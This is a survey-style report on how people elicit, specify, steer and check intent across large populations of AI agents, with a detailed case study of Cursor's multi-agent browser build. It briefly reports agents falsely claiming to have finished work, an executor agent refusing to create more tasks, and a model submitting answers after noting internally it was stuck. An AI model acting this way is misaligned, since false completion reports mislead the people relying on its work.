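# Specifying and Verifying Intent for Large Populations of AI Agents

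## Intent, tasks and why the number of agents matters

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as return text. For example, it can run commands, change files and call other programs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind agents that write software: the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn is over. Engineers call this software the *harness*. It also starts agents, gives them tools and background material, and passes messages between them when there are several.

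One person or company can now run an *agent population*, a large number of agents working on one goal at the same time. The largest figures come from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents working on one problem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Paying customers get smaller populations. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sets a limit of 300 agents at once (*Agent Swarm Capabilities*), and Anthropic offers "tens to hundreds" in one session of its coding agent (*Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*).

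Populations of this size need some division of labour. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, divides the work. A *planner* is an agent that splits a goal into tasks and can appoint other planners for parts of the goal. A *worker* carries out one task and returns a *handoff*, a report of what it did, any concerns, and any departures from the task. Cursor's workers do not communicate with each other and have no information about the larger system. A worker can therefore learn what the person wants only from the text of its task and whatever it finds in the files.

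The question of how to preserve a person's intent in this arrangement took its present form in the same article, which appeared in early 2026 after Cursor had used thousands of agents to build a web browser. Lin concluded that the work showed "the importance of eliciting, specifying, and understanding intent", which grows with scale, and named steerability and observability as areas for research. It grows because a population, though instructed much like a single coding agent, spends orders of magnitude more time and computing power following its instructions, including the unclear parts. Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had rated the prompts as more important than both the harness and the models. By July, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin identified "the right description of intent" as what was scarce in software engineering. That article compares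 a population of agents to a compiler, which turns source code into machine code, except that a compiler preserves meaning at every step and a population does so only with some probability.

These are one company's observations of its own runs. Cursor changed its instructions, harness and models during the same period, so the runs cannot show how much of any improvement came from better instructions.

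### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner of an online shop types, "Move our shop to the new payment system." The owner's *intent* is everything the move should achieve, including limits and preferences that the sentence leaves out. For example, nobody should pay twice for an order, and monthly subscriptions should continue. The accountant will want refunds on old orders to keep working, although the owner may not think of this until someone asks.

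The first step, *eliciting*, is asking questions. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system in which agents build and modify operating systems, starts from the premise that a first request rarely contains every boundary of a task. One of its agents reads the existing code, looks for missing or conflicting information, and questions the developer until the two share an interpretation. In the shop, an agent that read the code first might discover that the old payment company holds the subscribers' card details. It could then ask whether it would be acceptable for subscribers to have to enter their cards again. An owner can answer that far more easily than "Is there anything else we should know?"

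The next step, *stating*, is to write the answers down. An *instruction* is the wording a person or a planner uses to tell an agent what to do, such as "replace the old payment calls in the checkout page". A *specification* is a lasting written statement of the intended result and its limits that someone can judge the work against, such as "each order produces exactly one charge, and refunds on orders from before the move go through the old company". A *checkable specification* is precise enough for a program to decide whether the work meets it. Software tests are the usual example, and logical formulas are a stricter one.

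In *delegating*, a planner assigns the checkout page to one worker, refunds to another, and so on, perhaps across several hundred files. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists a 500-file migration as an ordinary use of its multi-agent feature. Each time a planner divides the work, it rewords the owner's request, and the worker does not receive any limit the planner leaves out.

Halfway through, the owner learns that the new payment company does not handle gift cards and wants to keep the old system for those. Telling the agents about this change is *steering*, and *steerability* is how reliably and quickly a person can change what agents pursue while they run. Steering is also needed to correct changes that nobody asked for. *Goal drift* is a gradual shift of an agent's effort away from the overall goal, often towards a local one. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) traces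 part of this drift to the summaries an agent makes of its earlier work to save space during a long job. Each summary loses some detail, which can include prohibitions ("don't do X"). If the owner had said not to touch live subscriptions before Monday, a worker could lose that instruction without deciding to ignore it.

To steer the agents, the owner has to know what they are doing. *Observability* is how much someone can work out from the system's records about what the agents are doing and why. The basic record is a *trace*, the time-stamped list of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code lets a user read the planned program of work before approving it, open any agent to see its prompt, recent tool calls and result, and pause or stop the run. This works well for a dozen agents, but with 300 the owner would still have to decide which ones to open.

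The next step, *checking*, is finding out whether the result is what the owner meant. *Auditing* means examining afterwards what someone asked for, what the agents did, and who authorised it. If a customer pays twice in March, the shop will want to know whether the owner's specification allowed it, a planner dropped a limit, or a worker guessed. In practice the steps overlap, since a worker's handoff may raise a question that only the owner can answer, so eliciting starts again in the middle of the job.

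### Meeting the specification and missing the intent

*Verification* means checking whether the work meets the specification, and *validation* means checking whether the specification matches the intent. Suppose the shop's specification consists of tests for the checkout page, and all of them pass after the move. Three weeks later the monthly renewals fail because the subscribers' cards are still with the old company, and the owner loses a month of subscription income. The work met its specification, but none of the tests covered renewals.

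*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a small example of the same failure. The task is to find the elements that two lists share. A language model wrote a formal specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because nothing requires the shared elements to appear in the result. The repair replaced a one-way implication with a two-way one, so that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Automated testing found the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. This method still needs correct outputs to start from, and Lahiri argues more broadly that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right.

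The clearest case at scale comes from mathematics. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. Of the 200 answers that human graders could mark definitely right or wrong after filtering, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 correctly solved a misread version of the problem, often a trivial one.

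Most of these misreadings happened because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions for technical terms that the database website lays out, so it chose other legitimate meanings. In one case Erdős's own published wording was wrong. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof, cannot help with these errors, because the proof is sound and the error is in the statement. The shop is an easier case because its owner, unlike Erdős, can still explain what they meant, provided that someone asks before the work starts.

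### Guesses that differ and guesses that agree

A request is underspecified when it leaves open choices that matter to the person. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together do not single out the intended actions. *Underspecification* thus depends on circumstances as much as on wording. "Move our shop to the new payment system" may be complete for a shop without subscriptions but badly incomplete for one with them. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, separates ambiguous information, which supports several reasonable readings, from missing information. "Move the subscribers first" is ambiguous if the shop also has newsletter subscribers, while the rule about old refunds is missing.

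Agents tend to fill such gaps by guessing. Ji and colleagues built 69 families of tasks from routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and worded each one in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague. They kept the environment and the correct action the same across all 32 wordings. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. These rates come from instructions that the researchers deliberately made vague, so ordinary requests should produce lower rates.

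A much lower error rate is still a problem once there are many choices. If a brief leaves ten choices open and an agent guesses each correctly 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten right. If 500 workers each face ten such choices, about 250 of their 5,000 guesses will be wrong, and about 200 workers will make at least one error. For a 50% chance of no errors at all, each guess would have to be right about 99.986% of the time, or about one mistake in 7,200 guesses.

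This assumes that each worker guesses separately. But the ten choices may all come from one brief that every worker receives, and copies of one model will often read an ambiguous sentence the same way. In the extreme case, the whole population makes only ten guesses and applies each one 500 times.

| 500 workers, ten choices, 95% right per guess | Every worker guesses separately | All workers share each guess |
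|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong choices | 250 | 250 |
| Standard deviation | about 15 | about 345 |
| Chance that nothing is wrong | below 1 in 10¹¹¹ | about 60% |
| Workers with all ten right | about 300 | all 500 or none |

The expected number of errors is the same in both columns, but separate errors are easier to detect than a shared one. When workers face the same choice and guess separately, roughly 475 do one thing and 25 do another, and a reviewer who compares their work will notice the difference. If all 500 share a misreading, they agree with each other, so comparing their work reveals no error. A shared misreading is easier to fix, though, because correcting a single sentence before the workers start removes it everywhere.

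Majority voting, a common way to make agents more reliable, suffers from the same weakness. Let each of N agents be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them being right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

Var = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

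If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as agents join, and the share of correct votes settles at p. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Comparing the two cases gives the number of independent agents that would produce an equally steady vote:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents, however many there are. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among one model's repeated answers to reasoning problems. At those values, 500 agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

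The formula describes how steady the vote is, though, and a steady vote can be right. *Odds Law* proves that a majority still converges on the truth if the shared influences never push the average agent below an even chance of being correct. The outcome for a brief therefore depends on how most agents read the sentence. If only 30% of them read it as the owner meant it, a single agent is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of 11 agents is right about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is almost never right.

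Experiments have found that even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where they had to judge a teammate, and found that they erred together far more often than independent guessers would. Most of the effect came from some teammates being hard for every copy to judge. An unclear brief could likewise be hard for every model to interpret, in which case mixing models might not help. These experiments used exam questions and a card game, though,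 so the correlation between models' readings of a real request could be higher or lower.

A large population can also do well on very little guidance. Martin and colleagues gave their 1,000 agents 60 statements to prove, a sentence on the classical route, some definitions and 47 results that were already proved. They made one agent the lead and told the other 999 to check with it if a task was unclear, but gave no advice beyond this on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves. Checking with the lead keeps the helpers consistent because they don't each have to guess, but a mistake by the lead can reach all of them. That risk was acceptable because the 60 statements were already in formal language and a program checked every proof. The shop's owner could similarly have a program confirm that each order produced one charge, but the owner would still need to decide whether subscribers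 should have to enter their cards again.

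## Finding out what the person wants

An agent must first notice a gap in a request. It can then ask the person, look for the answer in material it already has, or make an assumption and continue. The shop owner's sentence about the new payment system has gaps that suit each option. The agent needs to ask whether subscribers may have to enter their cards again, because only the owner can decide that. It may find the rule for refunds on old orders in last year's emails to the accountant. It can choose the wording of a new error message itself, which hardly matters because anyone can change it later.

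### Noticing a gap

The easiest method is to have the model rate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent to score the request from 0 to 1 before it acts. A score of 0 means exactly one solution is correct, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not state, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask the user for clarification. The method is limited by how well the model can recognize what it does not know.

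*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the self-rating with an experiment. A model first lists possible questions about a programming task, with two plausible answers to each. It drops questions unrelated to the required behaviour and questions that the text already answers, but it must quote the text that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs for the same answer agree on it, so that a bug in one program is not mistaken for a difference in meaning. If the outputs for the two answers differ on any input, the answer matters and the question stays on the list.

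Fang and colleagues tried this on 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. Averaged over GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, the method found 38% of the questions on the test's reference list, and 45% of the questions it asked were on that list. Simply prompting the same models to ask when necessary found 19%. The method did better but still missed most of the needed questions. It also depends on programs small enough to write six times and run in isolation, and the shop's migration doesn't meet that condition.

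### What a question is worth

A standard way to compare questions is *expected information gain*, the uncertainty over the possible goals minus the uncertainty that the agent expects to have left after the answer:

EIG(Q) = H(G) − E[H(G | Q, A)]

Here G is the person's goal, Q is the question and A is the answer. H is the entropy over the possible goals, −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits.

Suppose the shop owner's request leaves two yes/no choices open: whether subscribers may have to re-enter their cards, and whether refunds on old orders go through the old company. That makes four readings. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Asking only about the cards leaves two readings whichever way the owner answers, so 1 bit remains and the gain is 1 bit.

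The agent could instead describe one complete plan and ask, "Is this right?" A quarter of the time the owner says yes and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, three readings remain, or 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the agent gains only 0.81 bits. This question is therefore weaker here, although it would also yield a full bit if the agent had reason to think the plan had an even chance of being right.

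A more informative question is not always more valuable. If the agent can ask only one question before it guesses, asking about cards and asking about the plan work equally well. Either question lowers the chance that its best guess is wrong from 75% to 50%. (After the question about the plan, the agent knows the answer in one quarter of cases and has a one-in-three chance of guessing it in the rest.) Asking about single choices is better only if the agent can keep asking. Two such questions always identify the plan, while proposing plans one by one takes 2.25 questions on average.

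An agent should ask a question when asking costs less than the rework it is likely to save. Suppose redoing one worker's task costs $2, and a question costs the owner $10 in attention and delay. If the answer lowers the chance of a wrong guess by 25 percentage points, it saves 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 for each worker that depends on it. If only one worker does, that worker should guess. If all 500 do, the question saves $250. With these invented figures, the break-even point is 20 workers. This calculation assumes that someone can redo the work. If a wrong guess charges customers twice, the cost has little to do with the price of agent time.

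Looking for the answer spares the owner altogether, but the search may fail. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out how quickly it stops being worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

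With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance q(k) that search k succeeds after the earlier ones have failed falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third. An agent that has already asked the person and has nothing else to do should keep searching while the person is away, as long as q(k)(η + w/a) > c, where c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the person is free in any period. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws its question.

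Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the answer can arrive while it works, whereas searching takes time away from the work. So asking few questions is a poor sign of good judgement. Their model leaves out guessing and assumes that every record and answer is correct. They list guessing and errors in records and answers as things to add.

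### How well agents ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much missing information costs and how much of the loss agents recover by asking. They started from three existing tests of agents: office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) and the use of outside tools (MCP-Atlas). A language model deleted one or two pieces from each instruction. The pieces were of four kinds:

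- goals, such as what to deliver
- constraints, such as a budget or a cut-off
- inputs, such as which file to use
- context, such as which team "the team" means

The researchers then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see whether each gap mattered. Of the 285 versions in the final set, agents always failed without the missing piece in 121, had varied results in 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in 70.

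On the tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions, and 78% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached between 65% and 74%. On the office tasks, asking questions raised scores by only four to seven points. On software repair, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything. Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting the detail entirely, because agents confidently misread the phrase, whereas a missing detail might have prompted them to ask.

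Changing one note in the prompt changed how many questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions, and its score rose by 16.7 points. The additional nine points or so might be well worth 142 more questions to someone with one agent, but not nearly worth it to someone with 500 agents.

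*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that have several valid readings, which LHAW leaves out. Its 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries contain 1,131 *blockers*, gaps that an agent cannot get past by searching or guessing. For example, one query has to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, but nothing defines "quick". The agent can ask questions of a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool returns the missing fact if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

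The score, Ask-F1, penalises both needless questions and missed ones. Precision P is the share of questions that target a blocker, recall R is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives it 14.5%.

In April 2026 Trinh and colleagues reported that four leading models solved far fewer tasks when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. With all the facts supplied, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 5% to 39% when they had to ask. On software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The tasks are harsh, since an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. The GPT models seldom noticed missing information, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 often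 did. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models are much better. On 5 December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 in the same ranking, well above the 24% Scale Labs first reported, so something in the test has probably changed. Even so, the leader's score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. The pass rate does not measure how many needless questions an agent asked, which matters most to someone with hundreds of agents.

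Training helps too. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that addressed a blocker and penalized it by a smaller amount for each question that didn't. The model asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database queries also improved its work on software tasks.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, a *clarifier*, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. A real request does not come with a list of four readings, so nobody can compute its expected information gain directly. Deng and colleagues used a stand-in as the reward:

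R = (1/L) [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)]

G* is the true goal written out in L tokens, and x is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the question and its answer raise the probability the model assigns to the true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter scores worse than no question.

Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier on tau-Bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, with five agent models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4-32B). The clarifier asked an average of 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and brought no gain. The improvement is small, roughly two of the 115 shop tasks and three of the 50 airline tasks for each agent. The weaker agents, at least, may not have had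 much room to improve. Qwen3-8B solved 17.8% of the tasks with the clarifier and only 18% when given the customer's full intent. When Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, success rose to a peak and then declined, which they attributed to clutter in the conversation.

### When an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed the agent's judgement from the experiment to isolate the effect of timing. In 84 of the LHAW versions, they inserted the missing fact as a user message at a chosen point, from 10% to 90% of the length of a fully informed run. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all three kinds of work, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only the tool tasks. There were more than 6,000 runs in total. The table gives the average chance of at least one success in three attempts.

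| Missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, software repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, software repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

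On the tool tasks, learning the goal at 10% is almost as good as knowing it from the start, and by 30% most of the benefit is gone. Information about inputs helps less to begin with but fades more slowly. Gulati and colleagues explain this by commitment. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact, the value of learning it then is at most

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

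Nearly every action depends on the goal, so C rises at once. Only some actions depend on a particular file.

According to the paper's abstract, a late clarification leaves the agent worse off than none. This is true in a few cells of the table but not for software repair, where even a fact supplied 90% of the way through the task was better than none. Each cell contains only 18 to 28 pairs of model and task, which may explain some of the irregularities in the results. The office tasks provide little evidence because the agents failed most of them even with full information.

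When agents decide for themselves when to ask questions, they ask late. In 300 sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The experiments used single agents, but late questions about the goal are likely to do more harm in a population, because a planner that misreads the goal passes the mistake on to every worker.

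### One person and hundreds of workers

If 500 workers each ask one question and the owner needs two minutes per answer, the owner spends almost 17 hours answering. Most questions therefore need to be answered before they reach the owner, and the first chance to do this is before launch. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports a pattern from Clement Pang, who built an open-source system for running many agents. One agent interrogates the user and writes a specification, and a second agent only criticises it. This is a practitioner's advice and is not supported by measurements.

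An experiment by Trinh and colleagues suggests how such an interview could go wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the written database task and the chance to ask questions, without access to the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Agents notice many gaps only when they look at the material, so a few scouts could read the shop's code first and bring their questions to the interview.

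Once the work has started, a worker can check what the person has already decided. David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, described this at the event that Wroblewski covered. Before starting a task, Sentry's agent looks for earlier work on it, pulls in the related transcripts, and puts any remaining questions in an inbox. This is also advice, but Wang and colleagues tested a controlled version, in which agents running on gpt-6.1-sol searched packets of purchasing documents for a missing delivery limit. The agents recognised all 91 packets that contained the limit and rejected all 276 that did not, although the packets were full of drafts and superseded versions. Real records are less tidy, and even a clearly written decision can be out of date.

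A worker can also ask another agent. *AgentAsk* (2025) places a clarifier between two agents to decide, before each handover, whether the message needs a question and which agent should get it. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested which agents should question the person. Its system used one supervisor and five specialists, all running on GPT-4o, to book restaurants, hotels and transport for simulated users. Average success over five runs was 53.7% with no questions, 54.9% when only the specialists could ask, 55.5% when only the supervisor could, and 58.4% when both could. (The abstract reports a larger gain, from 54.5% to 62.3%, because it compares the best runs.) Conversations also became shorter, from 6.5 turns to 4.9. This supports having the supervisor ask general questions and the specialists ask technical ones, but the test included only five specialists. With 500, the specialists'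 questions would probably have to go through the planner, which may then answer with its own guess.

The remaining questions will often be duplicates, because 500 workers that share ten choices may send thousands of questions about them. Merging them means grouping the questions about the same choice, asking the person once, and sending the answer to every worker it affects, including those that guessed instead of asking. The risk is merging questions that only look alike. For example, two workers might both ask "Which currency?" when one means the currency the shop stores prices in and the other means the currency it displays. A safe rule is to merge two questions only if any answer to one also settles the other.

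Fang and colleagues merge overlapping questions within the list for a single task. They also check for questions that the text already answers, and removing this check lowered precision with GPT-5-mini from 36% to 26%. Merging questions across agents has not been tested this way. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, every task lacks a different fact, so no two agents need the same answer.

Those simulations do address the order of the queue. Suppose three questions are waiting. A is urgent, but a search will probably answer it. B is less urgent, and its answer is unlikely to be in the records. C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. If only A and B are in the queue, the person should answer A first. If C is there too, the person should answer B first, because the search will probably answer A and leave the person free for C. No method that scores each question separately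 can get both cases right.

Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations with 48 tasks, their method cost 12% less than a policy that ignored the competition for the person's time, and 59% less than always asking. In the trial with real models, which had four agents at a time, it cost 11% less than the policy that ignored competition when the person was seldom free and searching was expensive. That figure is an average over ten batches, and the results varied widely between them. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the method saved nothing over asking.

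### Wishes that form on seeing the result

People often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. When they do, an interview before launch collects answers that they will later take back, and asking more questions only produces more such answers. None of these experiments can show how common this is, because their simulated users always know the answer. Trinh and colleagues rejected any blocker without a single fixed resolution, Pu and colleagues gave their simulated user the original instruction, and Deng and colleagues used a reward that requires the true goal in writing. Expected information gain also assumes that the goal already exists and is merely unknown.

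The objection has little force when the gap is a matter of fact, such as whether the old payment company holds the subscribers' card details, because seeing a finished checkout page will not change the answer. When the gap is a matter of taste or judgement, it helps to show the owner something concrete. The method of Fang and colleagues produces suitable examples as a by-product, since it finds inputs on which two readings give different results. "If a customer cancels after we have shipped, do they get back $40 or $45?" is easier to answer than a question about refund policy. However, Fang and colleagues use these cases only to filter questions and did not show them to anyone.

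A small pilot goes further. At the earlier figures, five workers could build a sample for $10 before 500 start on work worth $1,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the sample changes the owner's mind about something every worker depends on, the pilot saves $100 of expected rework. It also reveals a change of goal at the point when evidence from Gulati and colleagues suggests the change does the most good. A pilot helps less with the monthly renewals, because the first real one comes weeks after the move. If the owner then finds the reminder emails too pushy, the agents will have finished long ago.

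## Writing instructions that thousands of agents will follow

The decisions that come out of the questions and the pilot have to reach the agents in writing. Someone working with one agent can watch it and correct a poor instruction, but thousands of agents may get almost no guidance beyond the text they receive at the start. Lin's account of Cursor's browser shows the consequences, because it covers the designs that failed and the instructions that went wrong as well as the result.

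### Cursor's browser and its harness

The browser, FastRender, began in November 2025 as Lin's side project. Lin told the blogger Simon Willison, in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that a browser made a good test because it is ambitious, well specified and easy to judge by eye. Public standards describe in great detail how browsers should behave, so Lin started with far more written specification than most people have.

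Lin first tried a single agent, asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and repeatedly telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan and often stopped and claimed to have succeeded when it was far from done. Lin then had the agent work out which tasks depended on which, and manually started more agents to work on them. They got more done, but the results were hardly better, because the agents had no way to communicate or to report problems with the project as a whole.

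Lin's next design gave all agents equal roles and one shared file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents had to lock the file before updating it so that two could not claim the same task, but they held locks too long, failed to release them, or wrote to the file without one. Twenty agents achieved about as much as one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. Replacing the locks with a check that rejected out-of-date changes reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

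Fixed roles came next. A planner set out the approach, an executor was responsible for completing the plan and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems. However, each round took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan written entirely in advance could not be based on what the workers discovered. Some agents kept working in a useless direction until the next round.

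Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor and let it run continuously. To limit drift, the executor rewrote its notes instead of adding to them, and its prompt contained reminders of the goal. Lin also removed the judge after finding that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor then began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself, refuse to create more than a few narrow tasks, and claim that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs. It had nine, from planning to merging code, including deciding whether the work was done.

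The final design is the arrangement of planners and isolated workers introduced at the start. A root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. Each worker edits its own copy of the code, so workers don't wait for each other. Lin also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

This system ran for a week without intervention. It made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. The average must have been much lower, since Willison reports nearly 30,000 commits for the whole project, which is under 180 an hour even if all were made that week. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running, roughly 300 to a machine. Cursor had split the browser into several sets of instructions, one for each machine, so people made the top-level division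 of the work. The machine that Lin showed to Willison was working on CSS, the language that controls how pages look, with nine planners and 111 tasks in progress.

Lin could stop a run once it had started but could not redirect it, so any mistake in the instructions remained until the next run.

### What the instructions left out

Lin first told the agents to implement the web standards and fix bugs. The standards cover obscure features as well as common ones, and the agents worked extensively on features that hardly anyone uses. A human browser engineer would probably have started with what most websites need.

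Lin had taken it for granted that speed was a requirement, but the agents began to balance it against their other goals only when Lin asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits. They also wrote code that used up memory or froze, which a person at the keyboard would have noticed, so Cursor had to add tools to manage the resources of running programs.

The first version was a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. The agents built it on an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin calls a failure of the initial specification. Future plans are easy to leave out of a request because they are not part of the task. If the shop owner never mentions the plan to sell in Europe next year, the agents might build a payment page that handles only dollars.

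The agents were also told to build the browser "from scratch", yet they used other people's libraries for parts of it, including Taffy, which arranges the elements of a page, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. An agent apparently adopted QuickJS as a stopgap while other agents were still writing the browser's own JavaScript engine. Lin admitted to Willison that the instructions had never defined how much the agents should write themselves. In a later run, Lin explained which kinds of dependency were acceptable and listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem.

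The libraries are the best evidence that wording mattered, because the agents changed exactly the behavior that the new text addressed. The evidence about speed is weaker, because the explicit request came with enforced limits, which might have been enough alone. Lin does not report comparing a better specification of the architecture with the original under the same harness.

### How outsiders judged the result

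Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous blogger embedding-shapes published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and embedding-shapes could not find a working version among the last 100 commits. Cursor had also left out build instructions but soon added them. Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's homepage was mostly correct apart from its buttons, and Willison's site was legible but had some misplaced quotation marks.

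Lin replies that Cursor allowed errors on purpose. When it had required every commit to be perfect, one typo could halt the whole system, and many agents would abandon their tasks to fix it. Once Cursor allowed some errors, they appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. This is compatible with what embedding-shapes found, because 100 commits are only six minutes of work at the peak rate, and a project that always has a few errors may never compile. But Cursor published its claims without a separate, cleaned-up version of the code, which Lin concedes a release needs.

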